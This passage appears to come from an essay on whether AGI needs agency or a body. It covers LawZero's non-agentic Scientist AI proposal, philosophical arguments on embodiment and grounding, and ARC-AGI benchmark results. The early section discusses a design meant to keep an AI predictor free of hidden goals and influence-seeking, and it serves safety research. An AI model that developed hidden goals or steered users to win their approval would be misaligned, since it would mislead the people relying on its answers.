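LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with Bengio as co-president, is developing the idea. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. Its main publication since then, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), presents a mathematical argument.

The design in the 2026 paper has a *Predictor*, which estimates probabilities, and an *Explainer*, which proposes statements that might help, as a sketch of a proof can help someone judge whether a theorem is true. The main safeguard is a training rule called *consequence invariance*. The training process may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for anything that happens because someone used its answers. Developers of ordinary chatbots break this rule when they reward answers that users like,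 since that selects for systems that influence people. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its answers, but its training would not have favored some effects over others.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They put the probability, at any stage of training, at no more than C × R. To get R, they group untrained Predictors by how inaccurate they are and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If no group had more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

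These figures are only illustrative, since no one can calculate C or R in practice. The paper supports a small R with the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. The Predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 replies to each of 100 users to let the chatbot severely harm many users who were healthy at the start. If each mistake had a 1 in 100 chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. But the mistakes might not be independent, since a Predictor that was bad at recognizing slow manipulation could make all of them for the same reason. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the tiny probability gives little reassurance.

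Even if the argument succeeds, it shows mainly that a predictor could lack hidden goals, not that it could become an expert in every field. The paper's claims about accuracy hold in the limit of ever more data and computing power. The paper also sets requirements for the step that separates facts from people's assertions, but does not supply a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. LawZero's research page also lists an experiment in which other developers' existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. By late 2026, Scientist AI was a detailed proposal with some mathematics behind it, and LawZero had not published a working system that could serve as an example of non-agentic AGI.

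LawZero also describes agentic extensions to the Predictor as a current direction of its research. *AI Safety* (2026) sets out a design in which an external program, or *scaffold*, receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates their likely benefits and harms before anything important happens. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues place any agency the system needs in the scaffold, and they give creative thought as an example of something that might need it. This example complicates the competence view, because if creative thought requires agency, the Predictor alone may lack part of what people mean by general intelligence, and the Predictor and scaffold together would be the better candidate for AGI.

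### The claim that "agent" is the wrong model

Gardner and Baulin (2025) doubt that AI should be built around agents. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, they argue that the concept of an agent is too vague and too human-centered to guide research on general intelligence. Formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles, and researchers have no agreed way to measure properties such as autonomy or intention. Gardner and Baulin also think that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing exact to the mathematics of a language model, which consists of operations on large arrays of numbers.

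Gardner and Baulin distinguish three kinds of system. *Agential* systems produce and maintain themselves, which only living things do at present. *Agentic* systems, such as AI agents, give an impression of pursuing goals, while *non-agentic* systems are tools that give no such impression. Gardner and Baulin suggest that general intelligence might come from something other than imitating individual human agency. They recommend more work on world models, on the behavior of whole systems and on materials whose physical properties do some of the computing.

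The paper's criticism weakens the claim that AGI must be agentic, because a requirement is hard to defend if nobody can say what would meet it. But the claim that an oracle is not an agent is just as vague. By the paper's own definitions, the hospital oracle might count as agentic, since a fluent machine that recommends treatments could easily give the impression of having aims. Some of the paper's alternatives don't support the case for the oracle either, such as theories on which intelligence comes from continuous interaction between a body and its surroundings, since the oracle has no body. The paper is a reasonable argument for exploring other designs, but it doesn't identify a non-agentic system that has general intelligence.

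### Whether choosing experiments brings goals back

Finding things out usually involves deciding what to try next, which looks like something an agent does. A system that only answers questions can't do science unless it can choose experiments, and if it can choose them, it seems to have a goal.

Bengio and colleagues answered in 2025 that choosing an experiment can be done by prediction. For each possible experiment, the system estimates the *information gain*, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories. It then suggests experiments with a high gain, and people carry them out. This calculation does not favor one theory over another.

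The patient with the fever illustrates both the method and a problem with it. If the probability of an infection is 0.4 and that of a drug reaction is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose a blood test comes back positive in 80 per cent of drug reactions and 20 per cent of infections. The test would reduce the uncertainty by an average of 0.27 bits. Stopping the antibiotic and watching the fever is also an experiment, and would reduce it by an average of 0.39 bits. A system that chose experiments only by expected information gain would therefore recommend stopping the antibiotic, although the patient has a 40 per cent chance of an infection that might then kill him.

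The proposal has the guardrail reject dangerous or unethical experiments in such cases. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave that decision to the designers and call it an important and very difficult question. So the critic is right that choosing experiments well requires values as well as predictions. Even reducing uncertainty is a goal, and the 2025 design trains a separate experiment generator to serve it.

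This shows that an oracle could not do science without goals somewhere in the process, but it can still qualify as AGI. People supply those goals when they choose the question, define the harms and decide whether to run the experiment. The oracle only serves a goal it is given, which is the weakest grade of agency and one it already had. A medical statistician who designs trials for other people's drugs is in much the same position, and her work still takes intelligence.

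Forecasts that influence events are harder. Suppose the hospital's manager asks whether a ward will run short of nurses next week. If the oracle forecasts a shortage, nurses who dread the extra work may call in sick and cause one. If it forecasts no shortage, they may all turn up. Either forecast would then come true, so the oracle can't choose between them on accuracy. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The manager would get a well-defined forecast, but of a situation she isn't in. In the 2026 version, the outer program chooses between forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect. An oracle that people consult about their own future therefore can't be wholly neutral, though someone else can set the rules it follows.

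Genewein and colleagues accept that high cognitive ability could in theory exist without agency. They also argue that an oracle which interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, whose only actions are text. If so, "non-agentic AGI" is a loose name for AGI with very little agency, and the practical question is how little agency is enough for AGI.

### Whether an oracle with missing abilities is general

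A critic could accept all of this and still deny that the oracle is *general*. An expert who had never learned from her own cases, or never noticed a problem before somebody mentioned it, would have large gaps in her abilities. On tests that score each ability separately, she would score low in those areas, however high her other scores were.

The levels that Morris and colleagues propose allow some gaps, since they require good performance on *most* tasks, and no human expert is good at everything either. But a gap matters more if many tasks depend on the missing ability, and learning is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues include learning and the efficient use of memory in their account of intelligence, yet for safety they design Scientist AI to start afresh with every question. Like the hospital oracle, it would need retraining to stay up to date, so the series of versions would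 learn from experience, though no single version would learn while in use.

Getting the oracle to notice problems is easier, since a timer could keep sending it the ward's readings. The oracle already had the medical knowledge and lacked only the prompt. A defender of the competence view can fairly say that it lacked initiative rather than intelligence, which is the distinction the argument began with.

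Some tasks are harder to turn into questions. A negotiator has to respond while the other side is still talking, and a teacher changes her explanation when a student looks puzzled. Someone could describe each moment to the oracle and ask what to do, but the answer would often come too late. The oracle could explain a great deal about teaching, and perhaps plan the whole lesson, without being able to teach the class.

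Whether the oracle is general depends a good deal on how people describe the tasks. It can say what should be done about a patient's fever as well as any specialist can. If the task is described instead as looking after the patient until the fever has gone, the oracle does the part that took the specialist longest to learn, and a junior doctor does the rest.

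## Whether general intelligence requires a body

The hospital oracle can't feel an abdomen or put in a drip, and connecting it to the hospital's computers wouldn't change that. Some people conclude that it could never be AGI, but their reasons can differ. One is that thinking is partly a bodily process, so nothing without a body really thinks. Another is that a system needs a body to *become* generally intelligent, because it has to learn about the world by moving around in it. Or they may mean only that AGI includes physical skill by definition, so any test for it should include physical tasks.

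Suppose a robot spends twenty years learning about the world, and engineers then copy its software onto an office computer and scrap the robot. If thinking happens partly in the body, the copy does not think. If a system needs a body only to learn, the copy is as intelligent as the robot was. If AGI includes physical skill, the copy is not AGI, but it could become AGI if someone connected it to another robot.

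### Skill, symbols and robots

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human expertise rests on bodily skill. The AI programs of his day stored knowledge as symbols and applied explicit rules to it, but skilled people mostly don't work that way. A nurse who puts in drips every day adjusts the needle to what she feels under her fingers, and she couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner do the same. Dreyfus thought that explicit reasoning also depends on this kind of skill, because people know which facts matter through practical familiarity with the world. A program without that familiarity would need a rule for deciding which facts matter, another for deciding when that rule applies, and so on without end.

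Language models weaken part of this argument because they learn patterns from a huge number of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. This is closer to how Dreyfus thought people become skilled, and the models often do pick out the relevant facts. His claim that know-how like the nurse's requires a body is still very plausible for putting in a drip, but less plausible for the oracle's diagnoses.

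In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols come to mean anything. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, since every definition leads to more unknown words. Harnad answered that some symbols must connect to things through the senses. Others can then be built from them, so a person who has seen horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from a description. He still applies this to AI in *Language writ large*, which holds that language models completely lack such grounding and suggests that constraints inherent in human language at a large scale can explain some of their apparent depth.

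Grounding a symbol in the senses doesn't require a whole body, however. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* similarly distinguishes grounded from embodied cognition, because factors outside the body can also ground a concept. A camera bolted to a wall connects a system to the things it films, even if the system has no limbs. If Harnad is right, AGI needs something like senses, and the oracle may already have a little of what he requires, since it receives scans.

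Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, thought that AI should have started with perception and movement rather than reasoning. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described robots he had built in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places it could see. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, without a central model of the world. Brooks based this order on evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive and move well, and then produced language and reasoning comparatively quickly. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once perception and movement are in place.

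Others have given the body a larger role. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from a 1948 report by Turing to Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who argued in 1999 that a body's shape, weight and friction help produce intelligent movement. The psychologist Linda Smith proposed in 2005 that human thinking develops through interaction with the physical world, as when infants learn how objects behave by handling them.

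Language models are a problem for Brooks's argument, because they acquired language and a good deal of reasoning without ever moving. The slow evolution of perception may show only that perception was hard to evolve, not that reasoning depends on it. A defender of Brooks can reply that people with bodies wrote the text these models learned from. That seems right, but it means a system can acquire what others learned through their bodies without needing a body of its own.

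In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came from a workshop held in August 2025, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that complex behavior in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. They also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be key to the "actual" kind.

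The lack of bodiless examples is weak evidence that general intelligence requires a body. Every agreed example of an intelligent agent also consists of living cells, and few AI researchers would conclude that AGI must. Fellous and colleagues count a physical, biological or simulated system as embodied if it is autonomous, keeps its identity over time, and both senses and acts on its surroundings. A character in a realistic computer simulation could therefore have a body. So the hypothesis is mainly that general intelligence requires continuous contact with an environment, which is close to saying that it requires agency.

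Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, also list embodiment among the problems that language models must overcome to reach human-level intelligence. But they mean "embodied sentience", which includes subjective experience and feeling sensations. A factory robot has a body and presumably feels nothing, so they are asking for consciousness as much as for a body.

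### Thinking without senses

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) is the most direct attack on the idea that thinking is partly bodily. Chalmers argues against the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He counts the body's sense of its own position and inner state among the senses, and says his arguments work equally well against the view that thinking requires the capacity to move.

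Chalmers asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

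Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, a system that thinks without senses, is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless something blocks the inference. A hidden essence might block it. Just as chemists found that water is H₂O, scientists might find that all human thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. Someone who believes thinking requires a body could then say that a machine doing arithmetic without senses only does something that resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that no current theory supplies a good candidate for this essence. He grants that some thinking is partly bodily, but finds it much less plausible that all of it is, and only the stronger claim would rule out a pure thinker. He adds that a machine that did everything thinking does would be on a par with us even if we called what it did something else.

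People who distrust arguments from conceivability won't accept this one, and Chalmers himself calls his case far from conclusive. The argument also leaves open whether a system needs a body to learn to think. Chalmers believes that a human born without any working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think.

A pure thinker would not be *generally* intelligent in any ordinary sense. It could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. But it would have no full concept of red, pain or walking, and arguably could not think about water or Barack Obama, because nothing would connect its thoughts to them. The oracle is closer to what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, which also understands and produces language. Language supplies much of the missing connection, since most of us can think about Obama only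 because other people have talked and written about him. A thinker/talker would still understand "red" only partly, relying on people who have seen it. That may be enough for many purposes, just as doctors who have never had a migraine still treat migraines well.

### The argument from paralysis

People with severe paralysis seem to show that intelligence doesn't require a working body. Stephen Hawking kept doing physics when he could move only a few muscles in his face. If bodily action were part of thinking, his thinking should have declined as he lost movement.

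The usual reply is that he had crawled, handled toys and walked before he became ill, and kept what he learned by doing so. This reply replaces the claim that thinking requires bodily action at the time with the weaker claim that it requires a body earlier in life. Chalmers's wording, "having had the capacity to sense", allows for such cases. A defender of the stronger claim can point out that a paralysed person still breathes, has a heartbeat and usually feels, sees and hears, so paralysis removes movement but leaves much of the body's contribution in place.

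Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence is generally normal. That counts against the idea that a child must explore by crawling or walking to learn how the world works. It doesn't show that a child could learn this without a body, since these children see, hear and feel, and other people move them around.

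Chalmers mentions a more extreme hypothetical case from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a being is exactly like someone who has lost her senses, except that it has just come into existence and never had any. If this being can think, then a history of sensing is one way to gain the ability to think, but thinking doesn't require it. The case is far-fetched for people, but copying a trained state is routine for software, so the office copy of the robot is hard to dismiss.

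### How language models rate words

Researchers have looked for the effects of missing senses by comparing how models and people understand words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The models received the same instructions as the participants. For a word such as "flower", these included rating how exciting it is, or how far one experiences it by smelling or through movements of the torso. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

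People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts a match wherever the researchers found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of rating | Dimensions | Matches, all four models | Matches, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor, such as excitement or size | 7 | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
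| Sensory, such as smell or touch | 6 | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor, such as use of the legs or hands | 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worst on movement, as someone who thinks learning requires a body would expect. But all six sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4, which had no body. In the study's earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's four sensory matches were for sight, touch, taste and sensations inside the body. GPT-4 had none of these senses, apart from whatever it got from images.

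Image training may explain part of the improvement. GPT-4 gained most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions that people associate most with sight, and this association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains. The figure was only 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. The two models in each pair also differed in other ways that their developers haven't fully disclosed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) add in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that language may already carry so much sensory information that the two are hard to separate.

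The ratings suggest that a system trained only on text misses some of what people learn through their bodies. But they measure how closely a system resembles people, not how capable it is. How strongly the oracle associates "scalpel" with the hand doesn't matter to a surgeon who asks it for the steps of an operation. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on this kind of task, so a system can close at least part of the gap without a body.

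Exam results support the same conclusion. Chalmers reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version also trained on images got equal or very similar scores on most standardized tests, including law exams. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argues that if researchers can find no measurable difference between grounded and ungrounded models, they have little basis for saying that grounding matters to their question. By that standard, grounding matters somewhat for rating words but very little for passing written exams.

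Newer models do better at rating words but not at a less structured task. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave abstract nouns to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. Asked about "art", a person might mention a painting, a favorite concert or a feeling of awe. Compared with people, the models gave more words that are merely associated with the noun and fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared the models' pattern of answers with people's across 293 nouns, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best model scored about 0.37, while two groups of people compared with each other would score an estimated 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better.

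When the same models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 stated dimensions, such as color, emotion and movement, larger models did better. The best reached about 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked but don't bring them up as people do. This difference gives some support to the view that *human* thinking about abstract things draws on the body, but a machine could be generally intelligent without making the same associations.

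### What people born blind know about color

People blind from birth offer a cleaner test of whether knowledge of something requires the matching sense. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) studied their knowledge of color in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind participants understood, like sighted ones, that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. They could also make similar judgements about objects they had never heard of if they knew what kind of thing each was. These findings contradict Locke's view that a blind person could never really understand color and could learn that marigolds are yellow only as an arbitrary fact. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, concludes that blind people's knowledge of color almost certainly comes from language.

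*Consensus Paper* reports that many blind people also know how colors relate to one another, such as that red is closer to orange than to green. Their brains don't seem to treat things they can't perceive as merely abstract. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes evidence that blind adults respond differently to the words "rainbow", which they can't perceive, "freedom", which nobody can perceive, and "rain", which they can feel.

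There are limits to what blind people learn about things they cannot see. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early in life share the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

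These studies are evidence against the claim that each concept requires its own sense. Harnad can accept their findings, because a blind person can build an understanding of "red" from many other grounded words. The studies are weaker evidence about a system with no senses at all, since blind people touch, hear and move. Blind people also learn from far less language than a model does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A body may therefore make learning much more efficient, even if a system with enough text can do without one.

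### Robots that start from language

Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. Many of these models build on one already trained on text and images, so they learn language before movement, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended. Chalmers notes that language models have proved surprisingly easy to adapt to controlling a body, with only brief further training. He takes this to show that knowing facts and knowing how to act are closely linked in these systems.

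Learning language still doesn't give a model physical skill. Jiang and colleagues describe the shortage of suitable data as a critical bottleneck for robot models. Developers collect recordings from vehicles on the road, generate artificial scenes, and have people demonstrate tasks while equipment records their movements and the forces they apply. They wouldn't need to do this if a language model already knew, as a nurse does, how to put in a drip.

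This evidence favors including physical tasks in a test if AGI is meant to have physical skill, because a system can answer questions about a task well and still perform it badly. The evidence doesn't show that robots need their bodies to become intelligent in other ways. To test that, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, give only one of them experience with a robot, and compare them on problems in law, mathematics or medicine that are unrelated to robots. If the model with robot experience did clearly better, that would support Brooks much more strongly than a robot learning to fold laundry would.

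### An agent without a body

Suppose the hospital replaces the oracle with an agent that works only through its computers. At eleven it notices the dangerously high potassium reading, orders a heart tracing, and messages the doctor on duty. Ten minutes later it checks whether she has replied, and at four it still remembers the patient. The agent has no body, but it acts toward a goal over many steps without new prompts. Anyone who rejected the oracle because it lacked agency should have no objection to this system, but anyone who requires a body should reject both.

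A system can also have a body but almost no agency. Many surgical robots have cameras and very precise hands, but move only as a surgeon moves the controls. An argument that AGI must act therefore doesn't show that it must have a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* makes agency and embodiment easy to confuse by including autonomy in its definition of embodiment. The hospital's agent meets much of that definition because it is autonomous, persists over time, receives information from its surroundings, and changes them. It lacks only a shape and the need to deal with the physics of its own movements.

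An AI agent without a body can't put in a patient's drip, but it can ask a nurse to do so. A senior doctor who gives the same instruction gets credit for treating the patient, but not for skill with a needle. Whether AGI needs that skill is mostly a choice about how to define the term. If AGI has to outperform people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter says, it probably needs some physical skills, though not necessarily this one. If it only has to match human thinking, a system can fail a physical test, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, for reasons unrelated to its thinking, just as Stephen Hawking would have failed because of his paralysis.

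A fairer test would lend the system a robot and time to practice, since people can learn to operate unfamiliar machines such as excavators and surgical robots. A failure would then be harder to blame on missing equipment. Controlling a body well takes perception, timing and prediction, which many would count as cognitive abilities even though they involve muscles or motors. The hospital's agent could take this test, but the oracle could only advise someone else how to move the robot, usually too late to stop a cup from falling.

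## Whether skill at answering and skill at acting come apart

An oracle may be too slow to deal with a falling cup, but in a turn-based game it could take an hour over each move and lose nothing, because nothing changes until the player moves. Such games can therefore help settle the main factual disagreement about agency: whether a system that answers hard questions well can also cope with a situation nobody has explained to it. If it usually can, agency seems easy to add to an existing intelligence, but if it can't, people who think general intelligence requires agency can point to something the oracle lacks. The most useful evidence comes from a series of tests called ARC-AGI, because the early tests require only answers and the latest one requires moves.

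### Learning from little practice

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first of these tests in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills, allowing for how much it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. A developer can make a machine skilled by giving it built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice, so skill alone doesn't show that the machine is intelligent.

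On this definition, the gigantic look-up table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent would have a great deal of skill but no intelligence. The hospital oracle's expert answers don't show whether it is intelligent, since they might come from millions of similar cases in its training. To find out, someone would have to test it on a kind of problem that was not in its training.

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This definition doesn't mention goals or actions. Under it, agency matters only because people learn some skills by trying things out.

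### Static puzzles and interactive games

In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and each one is unique, so memorized solutions should be of little use. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

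An oracle could take both tests, because each question comes with everything it needs and the task ends when it answers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. The foundation says this tests exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. This kind of goal-setting is less than the strongest grade of agency, because the designers have already chosen the goal and the player only has to discover it.

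The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level that an AI completes,

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

- **S** is the AI's score for the level.
- **h** is the number of actions in the human baseline, which comes from a roughly middle-ranking performer among the people who completed the level on their first attempt.
- **a** is the number of actions the AI took.

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, then h / a is 0.5 and the AI scores 25 per cent. Without the squaring, it would score 50 per cent. The limit of 1.15 stops an unusual shortcut on one level from distorting the AI's overall result. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

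Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. An AI that completed the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions, and then got stuck, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 25 / 15, or 10 per cent, for that game. The total score is the average over all the games.

### Why 92.5 and 7.8 are not on one scale

According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In the 2025 competition, the best of 1,455 teams had scored only 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Somebody who thinks general intelligence requires agency could reasonably point to GPT-5.6 as an example of a system that was excellent at answering but very poor at acting.

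But the two percentages measure different things. The ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles the model got right, while the ARC-AGI-3 score compares the model's efficiency with people's. An AI that finished every level of every game but used three times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 11 per cent.

Most people wouldn't score 100 per cent either. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in making the human score look low, but one would expect a figure well below 100 under the scoring rule.

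The choice of scale doesn't explain the whole gap, because models also failed to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two earlier models, which both scored below 1 per cent. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never used the two together to paint the required pattern. In another game, it completed the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken theory of what clicking did. On the second level, it kept applying that theory and got nowhere.

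Opus 4.7 showed initiative in these games, trying plenty of moves, but it failed to understand what it saw. A defender of the oracle can say that a system better at answering "What is the rule here?" would have won. The critic replies that players choose what they see, so a poor explorer has less to reason from. The recordings can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by showing a model a skilled player's exploratory moves, asking it for the rule, and comparing the result with how it does when it explores for itself. If the model did well only with the skilled player's moves, that would be much clearer evidence that a system can be good at answering but poor at acting.

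### What a better memory changed

OpenAI found another explanation for the low score. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move, so the model in effect had to work out the game again on every turn. It could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

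OpenAI's researchers reran the 25 public games with two settings that the company uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called *compaction*, summarized older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that the model's low score was a temporary artifact that better memory would remove, and this was true of a good part of the low score for this model.

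These scores are not directly comparable with the official ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 earned its score on private games that the foundation describes as significantly harder. The relevant comparison is between the two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the same model and games.

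People who think an oracle could be AGI can infer that the model already had much of the skill and needed only a notebook to use it. The other side can reply that memory is one of the things agents have and oracles lack. That is true of the hospital oracle, but memory is a rather ordinary thing to add, and nobody retrained GPT-5.6 to want anything or to take more initiative.

A better reply is that GPT-5.6 was not trained only to answer questions. OpenAI trains its models to reason over long tasks and use tools, so some of the skill GPT-5.6 showed once it had the notebook may have come from practice at acting. Ruling this out would require testing a model that became an expert without such practice, and the leading models of 2026 have all had it.

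### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the foundation's tests of OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the *Standard harness*, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9 per cent with the *Provider Adapter*, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter.

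Efficiency was no longer a weakness either. In one of the adapter runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could complete the games.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced only the 99.9 per cent score, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between the new model's 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent, since both came from the Standard harness. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

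By November 2026, the foundation had listed enough models with both scores to show how loosely the two go together.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.78% |
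| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the puzzles but about 70 points apart on the games. However, ARC Prize doesn't state which harness produced each score. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, close to the adapter result, so some scores may reflect better memory as well as a better model.

In the full list, every model that scores above 90 per cent on the games also does so on the puzzles, but GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 pass 90 per cent only on the puzzles. Doing well at the games seems to require the skills needed for the puzzles and some additional ones.

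Simpler programs are a partial exception. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a contest on early versions of the games in which a small neural network that could not answer questions beat every entry that used a language model. It learned which actions changed the picture and completed 18 levels, but it needed about 256,000 actions. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the games too easily and made the later ones more resistant to it.

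Targeted training may account for some of the better models' skill at acting. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less in Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than in ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole.

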